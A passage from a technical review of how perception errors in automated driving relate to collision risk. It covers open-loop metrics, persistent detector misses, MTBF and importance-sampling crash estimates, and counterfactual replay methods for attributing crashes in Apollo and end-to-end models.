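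The road score measures whether the vehicle stays on the drivable area. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight models that had both a NAVSIM score and a Driving Score from Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. The comparison tests planning scores, so it provides no direct evidence about mAP or NDS.

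They used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, did not correlate significantly with driving performance in a related set of seven models (−0.36).

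| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|
| Total | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 |
| TTC | 0.59 |
| Collisions | 0.45 |

The collision score is the weakest predictor, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it, which leaves little difference to compare. One model, SafeDrive, also lowers the correlation because it had the best collision score but ranked fifth in the closed loop. Excluding it raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.67, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

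Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. This can explain only part of the fall, because the scoring rules used for these eight results report slow driving separately and allow more time. Repeated runs of the same model can also differ by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between some models ranked next to each other.

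Collision scores predicted driving performance even less well when *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one end-to-end model. Versions with better open-loop collision and time-to-collision (TTC) scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The paper suggests this is because recorded traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle as real traffic would.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of end-to-end models on the same 36 routes that Schreier and colleagues used. Two established measures of planning error correlated with the Driving Score at only 0.22 and 0.56. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. These correlations may be lower than those for plan displacement partly because the measures compare the model's actions with an expert driver's, and a model can differ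 from the expert and still drive safely.

A score can also stop predicting driving performance once developers train a model to maximise it. Zhu and colleagues trained a planner to maximise an extended version of the NAVSIM score. Its open-loop score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but its closed-loop collision rate also rose, from 7.8% to 12.2%. The test had only 90 short drives, so the increase was about four collisions, averaged over three training runs.

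The researchers traced the problem to the start of each planned path, where the planned speed was 0.7 m/s higher than the vehicle's current speed. This error barely affects the open-loop score. But in a closed loop, the vehicle drives only the first half-second of each plan before making a new one, so it repeats the error every time and keeps gaining speed.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found that the original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They built 42 pairs of paths that were alike in everything the score measures, but one path in each pair ran against the direction of traffic for 8.8 m on average. The average difference in score was 0.00002.

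## From perception error rates to collision rates

The number of collisions to expect in an hour of driving depends on the detector's recall, but also on how long its errors last, how often they coincide with a dangerous traffic situation, and how the vehicle responds.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector runs at 10 frames a second and misses the car ahead in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in all ten frames of a given second is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. But if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, that probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.04, even though recall is still 90%.

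| Consecutive misses | Probability if misses are independent | Probability if misses persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.066 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.039 |
| 14 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.025 |

If a car were always ahead, independent misses would produce a detection gap of at least one second about once in 300,000 hours, while persistent misses would produce about 140 an hour.

A tracker also helps less when misses persist from frame to frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses are independent, the tracker reduces the probability of a crash from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁴. If they persist, it reduces the probability only from 0.066 to 0.025.

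Real misses tend to persist from frame to frame because detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, as *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) treat position errors caused by rain as independent because rain disturbs each frame separately. They contrast these with the errors caused by an oncoming car with an awkwardly reflective surface, which occur in every frame.

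A few persistent cases can account for nearly all the risk. If 1% of cars cause persistent misses and the other 99% cause independent ones, the probability of ten misses in a row is about 0.01 × 0.04, or 4 × 10⁻⁴. That is four million times the probability if all misses were independent, although the average miss rate is still 10%.

### The mean-time-between-failures model

Oboril and colleagues estimate the mean time between failures (MTBF), which here means the average driving time between collisions. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the share of time the vehicle spends in situations where such an error would cause a collision:

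collision rate = Σ (share of driving in speed range i × error rate in range i × share of that time in dangerous situations)

MTBF = 1 / collision rate

An error counts only if it would change whether the planner classifies the situation as safe. The full model adds up errors that make a dangerous situation look safe and errors that do the reverse, but the motorway example uses only missed detections that could lead to severe or fatal injuries.

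Oboril and colleagues took their traffic situations from HighD, a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drones. They counted a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was braking or the time to collision was below 5 seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100 to 130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
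| 130 to 180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | | | 19.9% |

If the error rate is the same at every speed, about one severe miss in five (0.199) leads to a collision. Human drivers on German motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. To match them, a perception system could have at most one severe miss in about 26,000 hours (130,000 × 0.199), or 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ an hour.

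Oboril and colleagues then tested the lidar detector PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset, because they could not find a large enough motorway dataset. They assumed the worst case, in which every car ahead was stationary and the ego vehicle was driving at the speed limit. PointPillars had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each of these frames as a separate error gives 12.1 errors an hour, 2.4 collisions an hour and a mean time between failures of about 25 minutes.

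Counting the three misses as three errors raises the MTBF to 2.3 hours. This estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only three events, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 11 hours. Oboril and colleagues present the example as an illustration and acknowledge that counting frames ignores how long each miss lasts.

The model also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain could break this assumption by causing both missed cars and sudden braking. But dangerous situations make up 19.9% of driving, so even if every severe miss occurred during one, the collision rate would be only about five times the model's estimate. Treating misses as independent from frame to frame can distort the estimate far more.

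The exposure figures are for human drivers, and an automated vehicle that keeps longer gaps would spend less time in dangerous situations. Oboril and colleagues also found that the distribution of speeds changed considerably with each HighD recording they added, so the dataset may not represent German motorways well.

Perception datasets are far too short to confirm the required error rates. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that even a rate of one false alarm an hour can't be measured on the 50 minutes of driving in the nuScenes validation set. If a system has no severe misses in 50 minutes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is still 3.6 an hour, about 90,000 times the limit for matching human drivers.

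### Adding duration and the chance of a crash

Salay and colleagues use a product of three factors for each type of dangerous situation:

crash probability = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a given situation, such as waiting to turn left while a car approaches. The misperception rate is the probability that perception makes a harmful sequence of errors in that situation, and the crash rate is the probability that this sequence ends in a crash. The misperception rate can account for errors that persist because it is defined over a sequence. Salay and colleagues calculate this rate separately for conditions such as rain or reflective surfaces, then weight each result by how common the condition is.

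Researchers can estimate how often a perception error leads to a crash by injecting errors into a simulation, or they can cautiously assume that every error does. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports collisions in 27.3% of simulated motorway runs in which the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

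Suppose a vehicle meets one dangerous situation an hour, and ten consecutive misses lead to a crash 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, the vehicle would crash about once in 33 billion hours. If 1% of cars cause persistent misses, it would crash once in a little over 8,000 hours.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the MTBF approach with a model in which the vehicle moves between driving states. The states differ by whether the vehicle is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is moving fast or slowly, and whether it is braking for a hazard. Perception can detect a hazard on time, detect it late, or overlook it. At high speed between intersections, an overlooked hazard stays undetected for 0.8 seconds on average.

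In one experiment by Popov and colleagues, the planner made no errors when perception detected a hazard on time, and perception missed one hazard in 1,000. The probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 0.1%. When perception missed one hazard in 10,000, the probability was about ten times lower. The absolute figures are much less certain than this ratio, because the researchers had no data on how often late detection ends in an accident and had to assume a value.

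The model also assumes that the time to detection follows an exponential distribution, so a hazard that has gone undetected for two seconds is as likely to be detected in the next moment as a new one. That assumption doesn't fit a car whose surface keeps confusing the sensors. Popov and colleagues recommend such models for early design, such as deciding how many failures to allow each part of the system. They note that once there is enough driving data to measure the accident rate directly, putting the same data into the model would give a less certain estimate than the direct measurement.

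### From a confusion matrix to a traffic rule

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates the probability that a vehicle obeys a rule written in temporal logic. The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each reported class for each true class.

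In the paper's example, a car drives along a road divided into cells, with a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. The pavement holds a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. When a pedestrian is present, the perception system reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, an object with probability 2/15 and an empty pavement with probability 3/15.

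The method builds a Markov chain for each true class:

1. For every position and speed of the car, and every class that perception might report, it finds the controller's next move.
2. It gives that move the probability of the reported class, adding the probabilities of any reports that lead to the same move.
3. A program called a model checker computes the probability that the chain obeys the rule.

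Suppose the car starts in cell 1 at 10 cells per step and can slow by one cell per step. It has just enough room to stop in cell 56, after ten steps. The controller slows down for both a pedestrian and an object, so either report will do in the first nine steps. But for an object it keeps moving at one cell per step, so the tenth report must be "pedestrian". The probability of a correct stop is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

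or about 9%. The paper prints this result as 0.895, ten times too high.

Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but it came with lower precision, which made the car stop more often when there was no pedestrian, so no setting was best for both parts of the rule.

The calculation draws a new, independent report at every step. If the first report persisted throughout the approach, the car would stop correctly with probability 10/15, or 67%. Assuming independence therefore makes perception look worse here, because one wrong report is enough to break the rule. The same assumption made the detector in the first example look much safer, because breaking the rule there took many wrong reports in a row.

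The method also uses the same confusion matrix at every distance, although objects usually become easier to classify as the car approaches. Accounting for distance would require a separate matrix for each distance range, with enough test data for each. The example covers only stationary objects, and moving ones are left to later work.

### Estimating very rare crashes

A vehicle in a realistic simulator has far more possible states than one on a road of 65 cells, so researchers estimate probabilities from sample drives. Plain sampling fails when crashes are rare. If the probability of a crash is 10⁻¹⁰ per drive, it takes an average of ten billion drives to observe one.

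Importance sampling makes errors more common in the simulation, then corrects for this with a weight:

weight = probability of the errors under the real error model / probability under the sampling model

Suppose a crash requires ten consecutive misses, each with a real probability of 0.1. If the simulation raises this probability to 0.5, about one drive in 1,000 crashes. Each crash is then given a weight of (0.1/0.5)¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the simulated crash rate by this weight gives the real crash probability, 10⁻¹⁰, which can therefore be estimated from a manageable number of drives.

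Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied this to emergency braking in CARLA. The ego vehicle follows 15 m behind another car at 70 km/h until that car stops abruptly. They trained a perception error model on the output of YOLO, a camera-based detector, for real images from KITTI. The model gives the probability that YOLO detects a car, based on the car's type, position, rotation and how much of it is hidden.

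The sampling model learns when to add misses. In each of ten rounds, the program simulates 100 drives and ranks them by a robustness value based on the distance between the cars. It then adjusts the sampling model to make drives like the few most dangerous ones more likely. By the end, the sampling model simulated detections at nearly the normal rate when the other car was far away, and more misses when it was close and a miss could prevent timely braking.

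| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Fixed 50% detection rate | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Fixed 50% detection rate, more drives | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed 50% miss rate produced the most crashes but gave far lower estimates of collision risk than the adaptive method. It added misses throughout the drive, including many that played no part in the crash, so the crashes it produced were extremely unlikely under the real error model. Its estimate rose ten-thousandfold with more drives but was still far below the adaptive one. Importance sampling can therefore badly underestimate risk when it rarely samples the most likely kind of crash.

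The adaptive estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, but three different robustness measures gave estimates between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is good evidence that the method gives consistent answers for this error model, though Innes and Ramamoorthy had no exact value to compare the estimates with.

The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not believable as a crash probability for a real car. The error model treats misses in different frames as independent, given the car's type, position, rotation and visibility. It leaves out lighting, weather and road reflections, which can cause misses in many consecutive frames. If such a condition made YOLO miss the car throughout one encounter in 10,000, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁴, or 20 billion times the estimate. Better sampling cannot correct this, because the error model gives such long misses almost no probability.

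### How much error a controller can tolerate

We can also start from the controller and calculate how many perception errors it can handle. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* does this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead. In the paper's model, perception switches randomly between detecting and missing that car, and the measurements contain random noise.

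The paper calls the system stable if the average squared deviation from the desired gap and speed stays below a fixed limit. Its proof uses a weighted sum of squared deviations,

V = xᵀP(i)x

where x lists the deviations and P(i) is a table of weights for mode i, either "detected" or "missed". The system is stable if there are weights for which the expected value of V falls whenever the deviations are large. This expectation includes the chance of switching modes, so the prospect of finding the car again can offset growing deviations during a miss.

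A simplified case with a single deviation shows how this works. Let the deviation grow at rate g while the car is missed and shrink at rate s while it is detected. If perception finds a missed car at rate f and loses a detected one at rate l, the average squared deviation stays bounded when

g < s × f / (2s + l)

In this example, s is 1 per second and f is 4 per second, so the average miss lasts 0.25 seconds. If perception loses the car once every two seconds of detection, l is 0.5 per second and the controller can tolerate a growth rate of up to 1.6 per second. If perception loses the car three times per second of detection, the limit falls to 0.8 per second.

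The paper used the same switching rates to test its controller against three common alternatives. At the lower rate, perception missed the car ahead 11% of the time, and all four controllers maintained the gap when that car drove at constant speed. At the higher rate, perception missed it 43% of the time. When the car ahead also changed speed, only the new controller remained stable, and cars using other controllers collided with the car ahead after about 4 and 7 seconds.

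These results depend on favourable assumptions. The controller uses different settings during a miss, so it must detect that a car has been missed. This is plausible for a car it was already following, but not for one it has never detected. It also still receives a noisy estimate of relative speed during the miss. The design assumes that the switching rates and noise levels are known, although the paper acknowledges that they can change with weather, traffic and lighting. A design for short misses may not remain stable when misses last longer.

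Stability is also a weaker condition than safety. Suppose the desired gap is 5 m and the root-mean-square error is 1 m. If nothing more is known about the error distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that errors of 5 m or more occur at most 4% of the time. A target of one collision per 100,000 hours requires a much stricter bound on large errors.

### Correcting perception while driving

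In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra leave the detector and controller unchanged and alter the measurements passed between them. Their method uses an invariant set, a set of safe states in which the controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely if perception is correct. For each measurement, a neural network estimates a range of true states that could have produced it. The software then passes the controller the most dangerous state that is in both that range and the invariant set.

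For example, perception may place a stopped car 30 m ahead, with an estimated range of 22 to 34 m. The controller then brakes as if the car were 22 m away. At 15 m/s, with the usual 0.3-second delay, this raises the deceleration from 4.4 to 6.4 m/s². If the stopped car is actually 20 m away, the vehicle needs 7.3 m/s², so the corrected braking is still too weak at first.

Miao and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays in the invariant set if the true state always lies within the estimated range and any control action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The second condition is reasonable for braking behind a car, but it leaves out traffic behind the ego vehicle, which unnecessary braking can endanger.

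Tests of the method covered 54 CARLA scenarios that combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. With perfect perception, every drive was safe. With learned camera-based perception, only the nine drives in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. Those drives took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the vehicle did not stay safe simply by stopping or crawling.

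The correction helped some controllers much more than others. The three controllers used the same speed control but steered differently, and each had 15 unsafe drives before the correction. The correction made all 15 safe for one controller, 12 for another and 6 for the third. A perception requirement derived for one controller may therefore be too loose for another.

In all 12 drives that remained unsafe, the true state fell outside the estimated range at least once. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the range's failures to contain the true state were independent, the chance of 100 consecutive measurements without one would be about 0.01%. The proof therefore covers few complete drives, and the 33 successes are mainly experimental evidence that many such failures do no harm. The network learned its ranges from three hours of simulated driving,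 so fog or glare of a kind not in that data could make them too narrow without any warning to the controller.

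## Tracing a collision back to perception, in modular and end-to-end systems

Detectors make small errors in almost every frame, so some perception error precedes nearly every collision, whether or not it contributed. Engineers can check the error's role with a counterfactual test, replaying the crash in a simulator with the same traffic and software but giving the planner the true object list. If the collision doesn't happen in the replay, it depended on the perception error. If it still happens, correcting perception alone was not enough to prevent it.

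### Crashes with more than one fault

In this example, the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s, with the usual 0.3-second delay before braking. If perception is correct, the car enters the object list when it is 40 m away, and if the brakes are sound, the vehicle can decelerate at 8 m/s². The table shows three crashes in which the system detects the car late. In two of them, a control fault also weakens the brakes.

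| | Late detection only | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, each enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at first detection | 15 m | 25 m | 15 m |
| Hardest braking available | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Original drive | Hits at 7.5 m/s | Hits at 7.8 m/s | Hits at 13.5 m/s |
| Replay with perception corrected | Stops | Stops | Hits at 9.1 m/s |
| Replay with brakes corrected | Hits at 7.5 m/s | Stops | Hits at 7.5 m/s |
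| Replay with both corrected | Stops | Stops | Stops |

If a crash occurs only when both faults are present, correcting either one prevents it. Both are causes, but a team that stops after the first replay that avoids the crash will find only one. The Austin school-bus violation probably had two such causes, since either a more certain perception system or a correct answer from the remote assistant could have prevented it.

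When either of two faults is enough to cause the collision, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. To find such pairs, engineers have to test combinations of corrections, and four correctable components give 15 combinations. Recording the impact speed also helps. In the last column, correcting perception cuts the impact speed from 13.5 to 9.1 m/s, which shows that late detection made the crash worse.

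The result of a replay also depends on what counts as correct perception. A replay of the Tempe crash could correct only the system's changing label for Elaine Herzberg, or also restore the record of her past positions, and the two replays might end differently. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, use this crash to show the limits of reading logs. The logs rule out a missed detection and a control fault, but can't show whether the wrong predictions came from the prediction software or from the labels it received.

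### An automated test for Apollo

Wan and colleagues automated the counterfactual test for Apollo 7.0. A simulator holds the true state of every object, so their tool can replace Apollo's estimates of surrounding objects, their future paths or the vehicle's own position with the true values. To remove control errors, it moves the simulated vehicle exactly along the planned trajectory.

Nobody has an ideal planner to substitute, so the tool tests planning by elimination. It corrects the other components together, and if the violation persists, it attributes the violation to planning. Otherwise it corrects perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time, in that order, and reports the first correction that removes the violation. It tests perception before prediction because substituting true future paths can also remove a position error that came from perception.

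This procedure would report only perception for the crash that needed both faults, and no component for the crash that either fault alone would have caused. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single faulty component, but argue that two independent faults rarely coincide. If a Waymo vehicle drives 18,000 miles between human takeovers, the chance that a given bug acts in any one mile is below 1 in 18,000, and the chance that two independent bugs both act in that mile is below 1 in 324 million. But faults are not always independent, since heavy rain can disturb detection and localisation together. Many single faults also cause no crash, so drives that end in a crash are more likely than other drives to involve several faults.

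After identifying the component, the tool searches for the last message whose correction could still have prevented the violation. For the stopped car, this is the object list that perception sends when the vehicle is about 18.6 m away, the shortest distance in which it can stop. A two-minute drive contains about 1,200 lists at ten a second, and a binary search finds the right one in about ten replays. No two simulated drives are identical, so the tool matches messages between them by the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration.

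The researchers tested the tool on real bugs and on faults they injected. They searched 9,711 merged code changes in Apollo's public repository and could reconstruct six bugs that led to violations, then added two from earlier research. For the injected faults, they used US crash reports to build five kinds of collision: with pedestrians, cars ahead, static objects, parked cars and roadside structures. The perception faults included missed objects and wrong bounding boxes, distances and speeds.

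The tool identified the right component every time. It also found a faulty message in every case except one of the five control faults, where its answer was less than a second off. It took at most about 20 minutes, whereas an experienced researcher could spend half a day or more on one drive.

The perfect score is less informative about perception than it looks, because only one of the eight real bugs was in perception and the other seven were in planning. Each injected case contained one known fault, so the benchmark did not include the crashes that are hardest to attribute.

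While building it, Wan and colleagues found that no change to the object-detection results could make Apollo leave its lane and hit a roadside structure. Apollo works out its lane from localisation and a stored map, so they had to inject faults into localisation, planning or control to cause this kind of crash. So when a vehicle with this design drifts off the road, investigators have good reason to check localisation before object detection. The finding doesn't apply to a system that detects its lanes with cameras.

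### ROCAS: changing the scene, then the settings

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, look for the object that triggered an accident and the software setting that allowed it. Their method has four steps:

1. Replay the accident in a simulator.
2. Change the surroundings until the smallest possible change prevents the accident. The changed object is the trigger.
3. Compare the messages from the two drives to find the module whose output diverged first.
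4. Restore the surroundings and change that module's settings until the smallest possible change prevents the accident.

The third step makes the search practical. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found no answer in 12 hours.

In one example, a research system called LAV stopped in the middle of a roundabout. LAV brakes when a neural network gives a braking probability above 0.1, and a red truck that resembled a red light had raised that probability to about 0.2. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold prevented the stop.

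Feng and colleagues applied the method to 144 simulated accidents and unnecessary emergency stops, which they grouped into 12 types.

| What happened | System | Cases | First module to diverge | Setting whose change prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated a slow car as stationary | Apollo | 37 | Prediction | Speed limit for "stationary", 0.99 to 0.50 |
| Stopped for two parked vehicles despite a wide enough gap | Apollo | 3 | Planning | Sideways buffer, 0.6 to 0.2 |
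| Hit an oncoming truck during a left turn | Apollo | 3 | Planning | Minimum overtaking distance, 10 to 40 |
| Overtook a left-turning vehicle too aggressively | Apollo | 43 | Planning | Yielding distance, 5 to 2 |
| Wavered between overtaking and yielding | Apollo | 36 | Planning | Overtaking time buffer, 3 to 2 |
| Hit a truck skidding on a wet road | Apollo | 2 | Planning | Safety buffer, 0.1 to 1.0 |
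| Collided with a vehicle from the side or behind | Apollo | 4 | Perception | None found |
| Hit a kerb or vegetation | LAV | 3 | Perception | None found |
| Mistook a red truck for a red light | LAV | 5 | Perception | Braking threshold, 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Obeyed the wrong traffic light | LAV | 2 | Perception | Braking threshold, 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Hit a wide truck during a right turn | LAV | 2 | Planning | Distance threshold for moving objects, 2.5 to 3.5 |
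| Predicted a cyclist's path wrongly | LAV | 4 | Prediction | Distance threshold for static objects, 1.0 to 0.5 |

Planning diverged first in 89 cases, prediction in 41 and perception in 14. These shares are weak evidence about crashes on real roads, because the cases came from published tools that search for failures in simulation. Feng and colleagues attribute the seven cases without a successful setting to missing features, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind.

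Changing a setting may prevent an accident even if the setting wasn't the fault. With a braking threshold of 0.9, LAV would no longer stop for the wrong light, but it would also drive through a real red light to which its network gave a braking probability of 0.8. The researchers tested their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives, and more of the drives succeeded, but this test would probably not reveal a new failure at an ordinary red light.

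In one of the slow-car accidents, described by Feng and colleagues, the car was moving at 0.98 m/s, and Apollo treated cars slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. Making the car slightly faster or lowering the limit prevented the collision. Near such a limit, even a tiny error in perceived speed could determine whether the autonomous vehicle crashes.

### MoDitector: finding failures of one chosen module

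In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) search for collisions in which one chosen module is at fault and the others work correctly. They used Pylot, an open-source modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They first examined 363 collisions found by two older search tools. Only 126 met their test for a single-module failure, and only 15 of those were perception failures. In most of the other 237, several modules made errors, which counts against the single-fault assumption in the Apollo tool.

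MoDitector has to separate prediction errors from the perception errors that feed into them. It does this by shifting an object's true future path by perception's current position error:

reference position = true future position + (perceived position now − true position now)

It then measures how far the prediction lies from this reference. For example, a car is 3.5 m to the right of the ego vehicle, but perception places it at 3.0 m. The car starts to change lanes, and half a second later its true position is 3.2 m. The reference position is 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7 m. A prediction of 2.7 m therefore has zero error, even though it is 0.5 m from the true position, because that difference comes entirely from perception. A prediction of 3.0 m, which misses the lane change, has an error of 0.3 m.

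The shift corrects only for position. If perception overestimates the car's speed by 2 m/s, a prediction based on that speed is 1 m too far ahead after half a second, and MoDitector counts the extra metre as a prediction error.

MoDitector measures perception error from the average overlap between detected and true boxes, with more weight on nearby objects. As printed, the formula covers only detected objects, so a missed car adds nothing to the error. The formula can also count a perfect detection as an error. If the only object in view is 60% of the way to the edge of the perception range, a perfect box gets an error of 0.6, above the limit of 0.5.

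MoDitector searched each of four traffic scenarios for three hours and found an average total of 55.3 perception failures, compared with 18.3 for the best older tool. For prediction failures, the totals were 75.3 and 25.3. To check the attributions, Wang and colleagues replayed each collision with the suspect module corrected. Correcting perception prevented 89.2% of the collisions that MoDitector had attributed to it.

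The equivalent figure for planning and control was 100%, but the researchers had "corrected" those modules by making the vehicle brake immediately. Emergency braking can prevent a collision whatever its cause, so this result is weak evidence that planning or control was at fault.

MoDitector also analyses only the last half-second before impact. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s towards a stopped car can no longer stop in time once it is about 1.2 seconds from impact, so the detection failure that caused the crash can occur entirely before this window. Half a second is also too short to avoid a fast crash by braking, so the prevented collisions must mostly have involved low closing speeds or near misses. The Apollo tool's search for the last useful message works better for late detections.

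Errors in a module's output often do no harm. When Wang and colleagues randomly altered the detected boxes in 100 normal drives, changes of up to 10% caused a failure in about 3% of drives, and changes of up to 50% did so in 19%. An error logged shortly before a crash may therefore not have contributed to it, and a replay is needed to confirm its role.

### Why end-to-end models resist the test

An end-to-end driving model has no object list that engineers can correct to change the planned path. Some models, such as UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive, do output object boxes, but their planning parts use learned features, which are numbers computed inside the network, so correcting the boxes would not change the path. Engineers can't correct the features instead, because nobody knows which values would represent a perfectly perceived scene. Feng and colleagues say that, for such systems, ROCAS can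 find the object that triggered the collision but not the module at fault.

One substitute is to degrade the sensor input. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) replaced their end-to-end model's camera images with black frames. On 240 recorded samples, the average error at the end of a 2.5-second plan rose from 1.02 to 1.56 m. This shows that the model uses its images, but the rise is small because the model also receives its own recent motion and a target point on its route, which are often enough to predict ordinary driving.

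Black frames hide the road and all the traffic at once, so they can't show which object mattered. They are also unlike a model's normal input, which may itself cause some of the error. Removing a single object from a simulated scene is more precise. If removing a parked truck prevents the crash, the truck triggered it. But this test doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the truck, misjudged its position, or detected it correctly and planned badly.

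### NeuroNCAP and the models' own detections

Some models output boxes, which offer another way to look for perception failure. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used them in *NeuroNCAP* to examine crashes of UniAD and VAD. Their simulator learns a 3D scene from recorded camera images, then renders it from wherever the ego vehicle drives. They inserted a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle that the ego vehicle would hit after about four seconds if it did not react.

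They also built a simple driver that used the models' own detections. It kept a constant speed and braked only when a detected object lay within 2 m of the vehicle's centreline and less than two seconds ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Source of the driving decision | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD's network | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
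| VAD's network | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| UniAD with an added collision-avoidance step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD with an added collision-avoidance step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |

For stationary vehicles, the result is strong evidence against a perception failure. The models' detections were good enough for a crude rule to avoid more than 90% of the collisions, yet the models' own planned paths hit the vehicle in most runs. The test keeps perception and replaces the planner, which is the reverse of the usual counterfactual test.

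The braking rule can't settle the other two cases, because braking alone cannot avoid an oncoming vehicle and a crossing vehicle may enter the rule's corridor too late. UniAD detected crossing vehicles 15 to 25 m away 96% of the time, compared with 64% for VAD, partly because VAD covers only 15 m to each side. Some of VAD's side collisions may therefore have started with a missed detection. However, even a correct box doesn't prove that the planning part used the same information.

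Such tests depend on realistic images. Ljungbergh and colleagues checked the realism by running both models on real and rendered versions of the same drives. UniAD's NDS barely changed, from 0.490 to 0.489, but VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The simulator couldn't render pedestrians or rain accurately, and very close objects sometimes looked distorted. Tests in a sensor-realistic simulator can show that a model crashes and which change to the scene prevents the crash, but they can't by themselves show whether perception or planning failed.

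NeuroNCAP also gives a score of 5 for avoiding a collision, and otherwise

score = 4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / impact speed without any reaction)

so halving the impact speed earns 2 points. Without the collision-avoidance step, UniAD averaged 0.73 and VAD 0.66. A later model that combines vision, language and driving, presented in *Reasoning-VLA* (2025), scored 2.25 and collided in 59.4% of runs. By November 2026 an adapted version of SparseDrive had reached 3.96, with collisions in 28.2% of runs. Newer simulators also render recorded scenes in response to the model's driving, and *Lao Siji* (2026) tests models in three of them, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey.

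In AlpaSim, Hiratsuka and colleagues added a separate detector and a braking rule to their end-to-end model. This cut the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11 out of 150, but the number in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind rose from 15 to 24. The drop in at-fault collisions means the camera images contained enough information to prevent many of them. But because the detector was separate, we can't tell whether the model's own perception had extracted that information. The gain may also be overstated, since the researchers tuned the rule on the same scenes.

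### Retraining one part of the model

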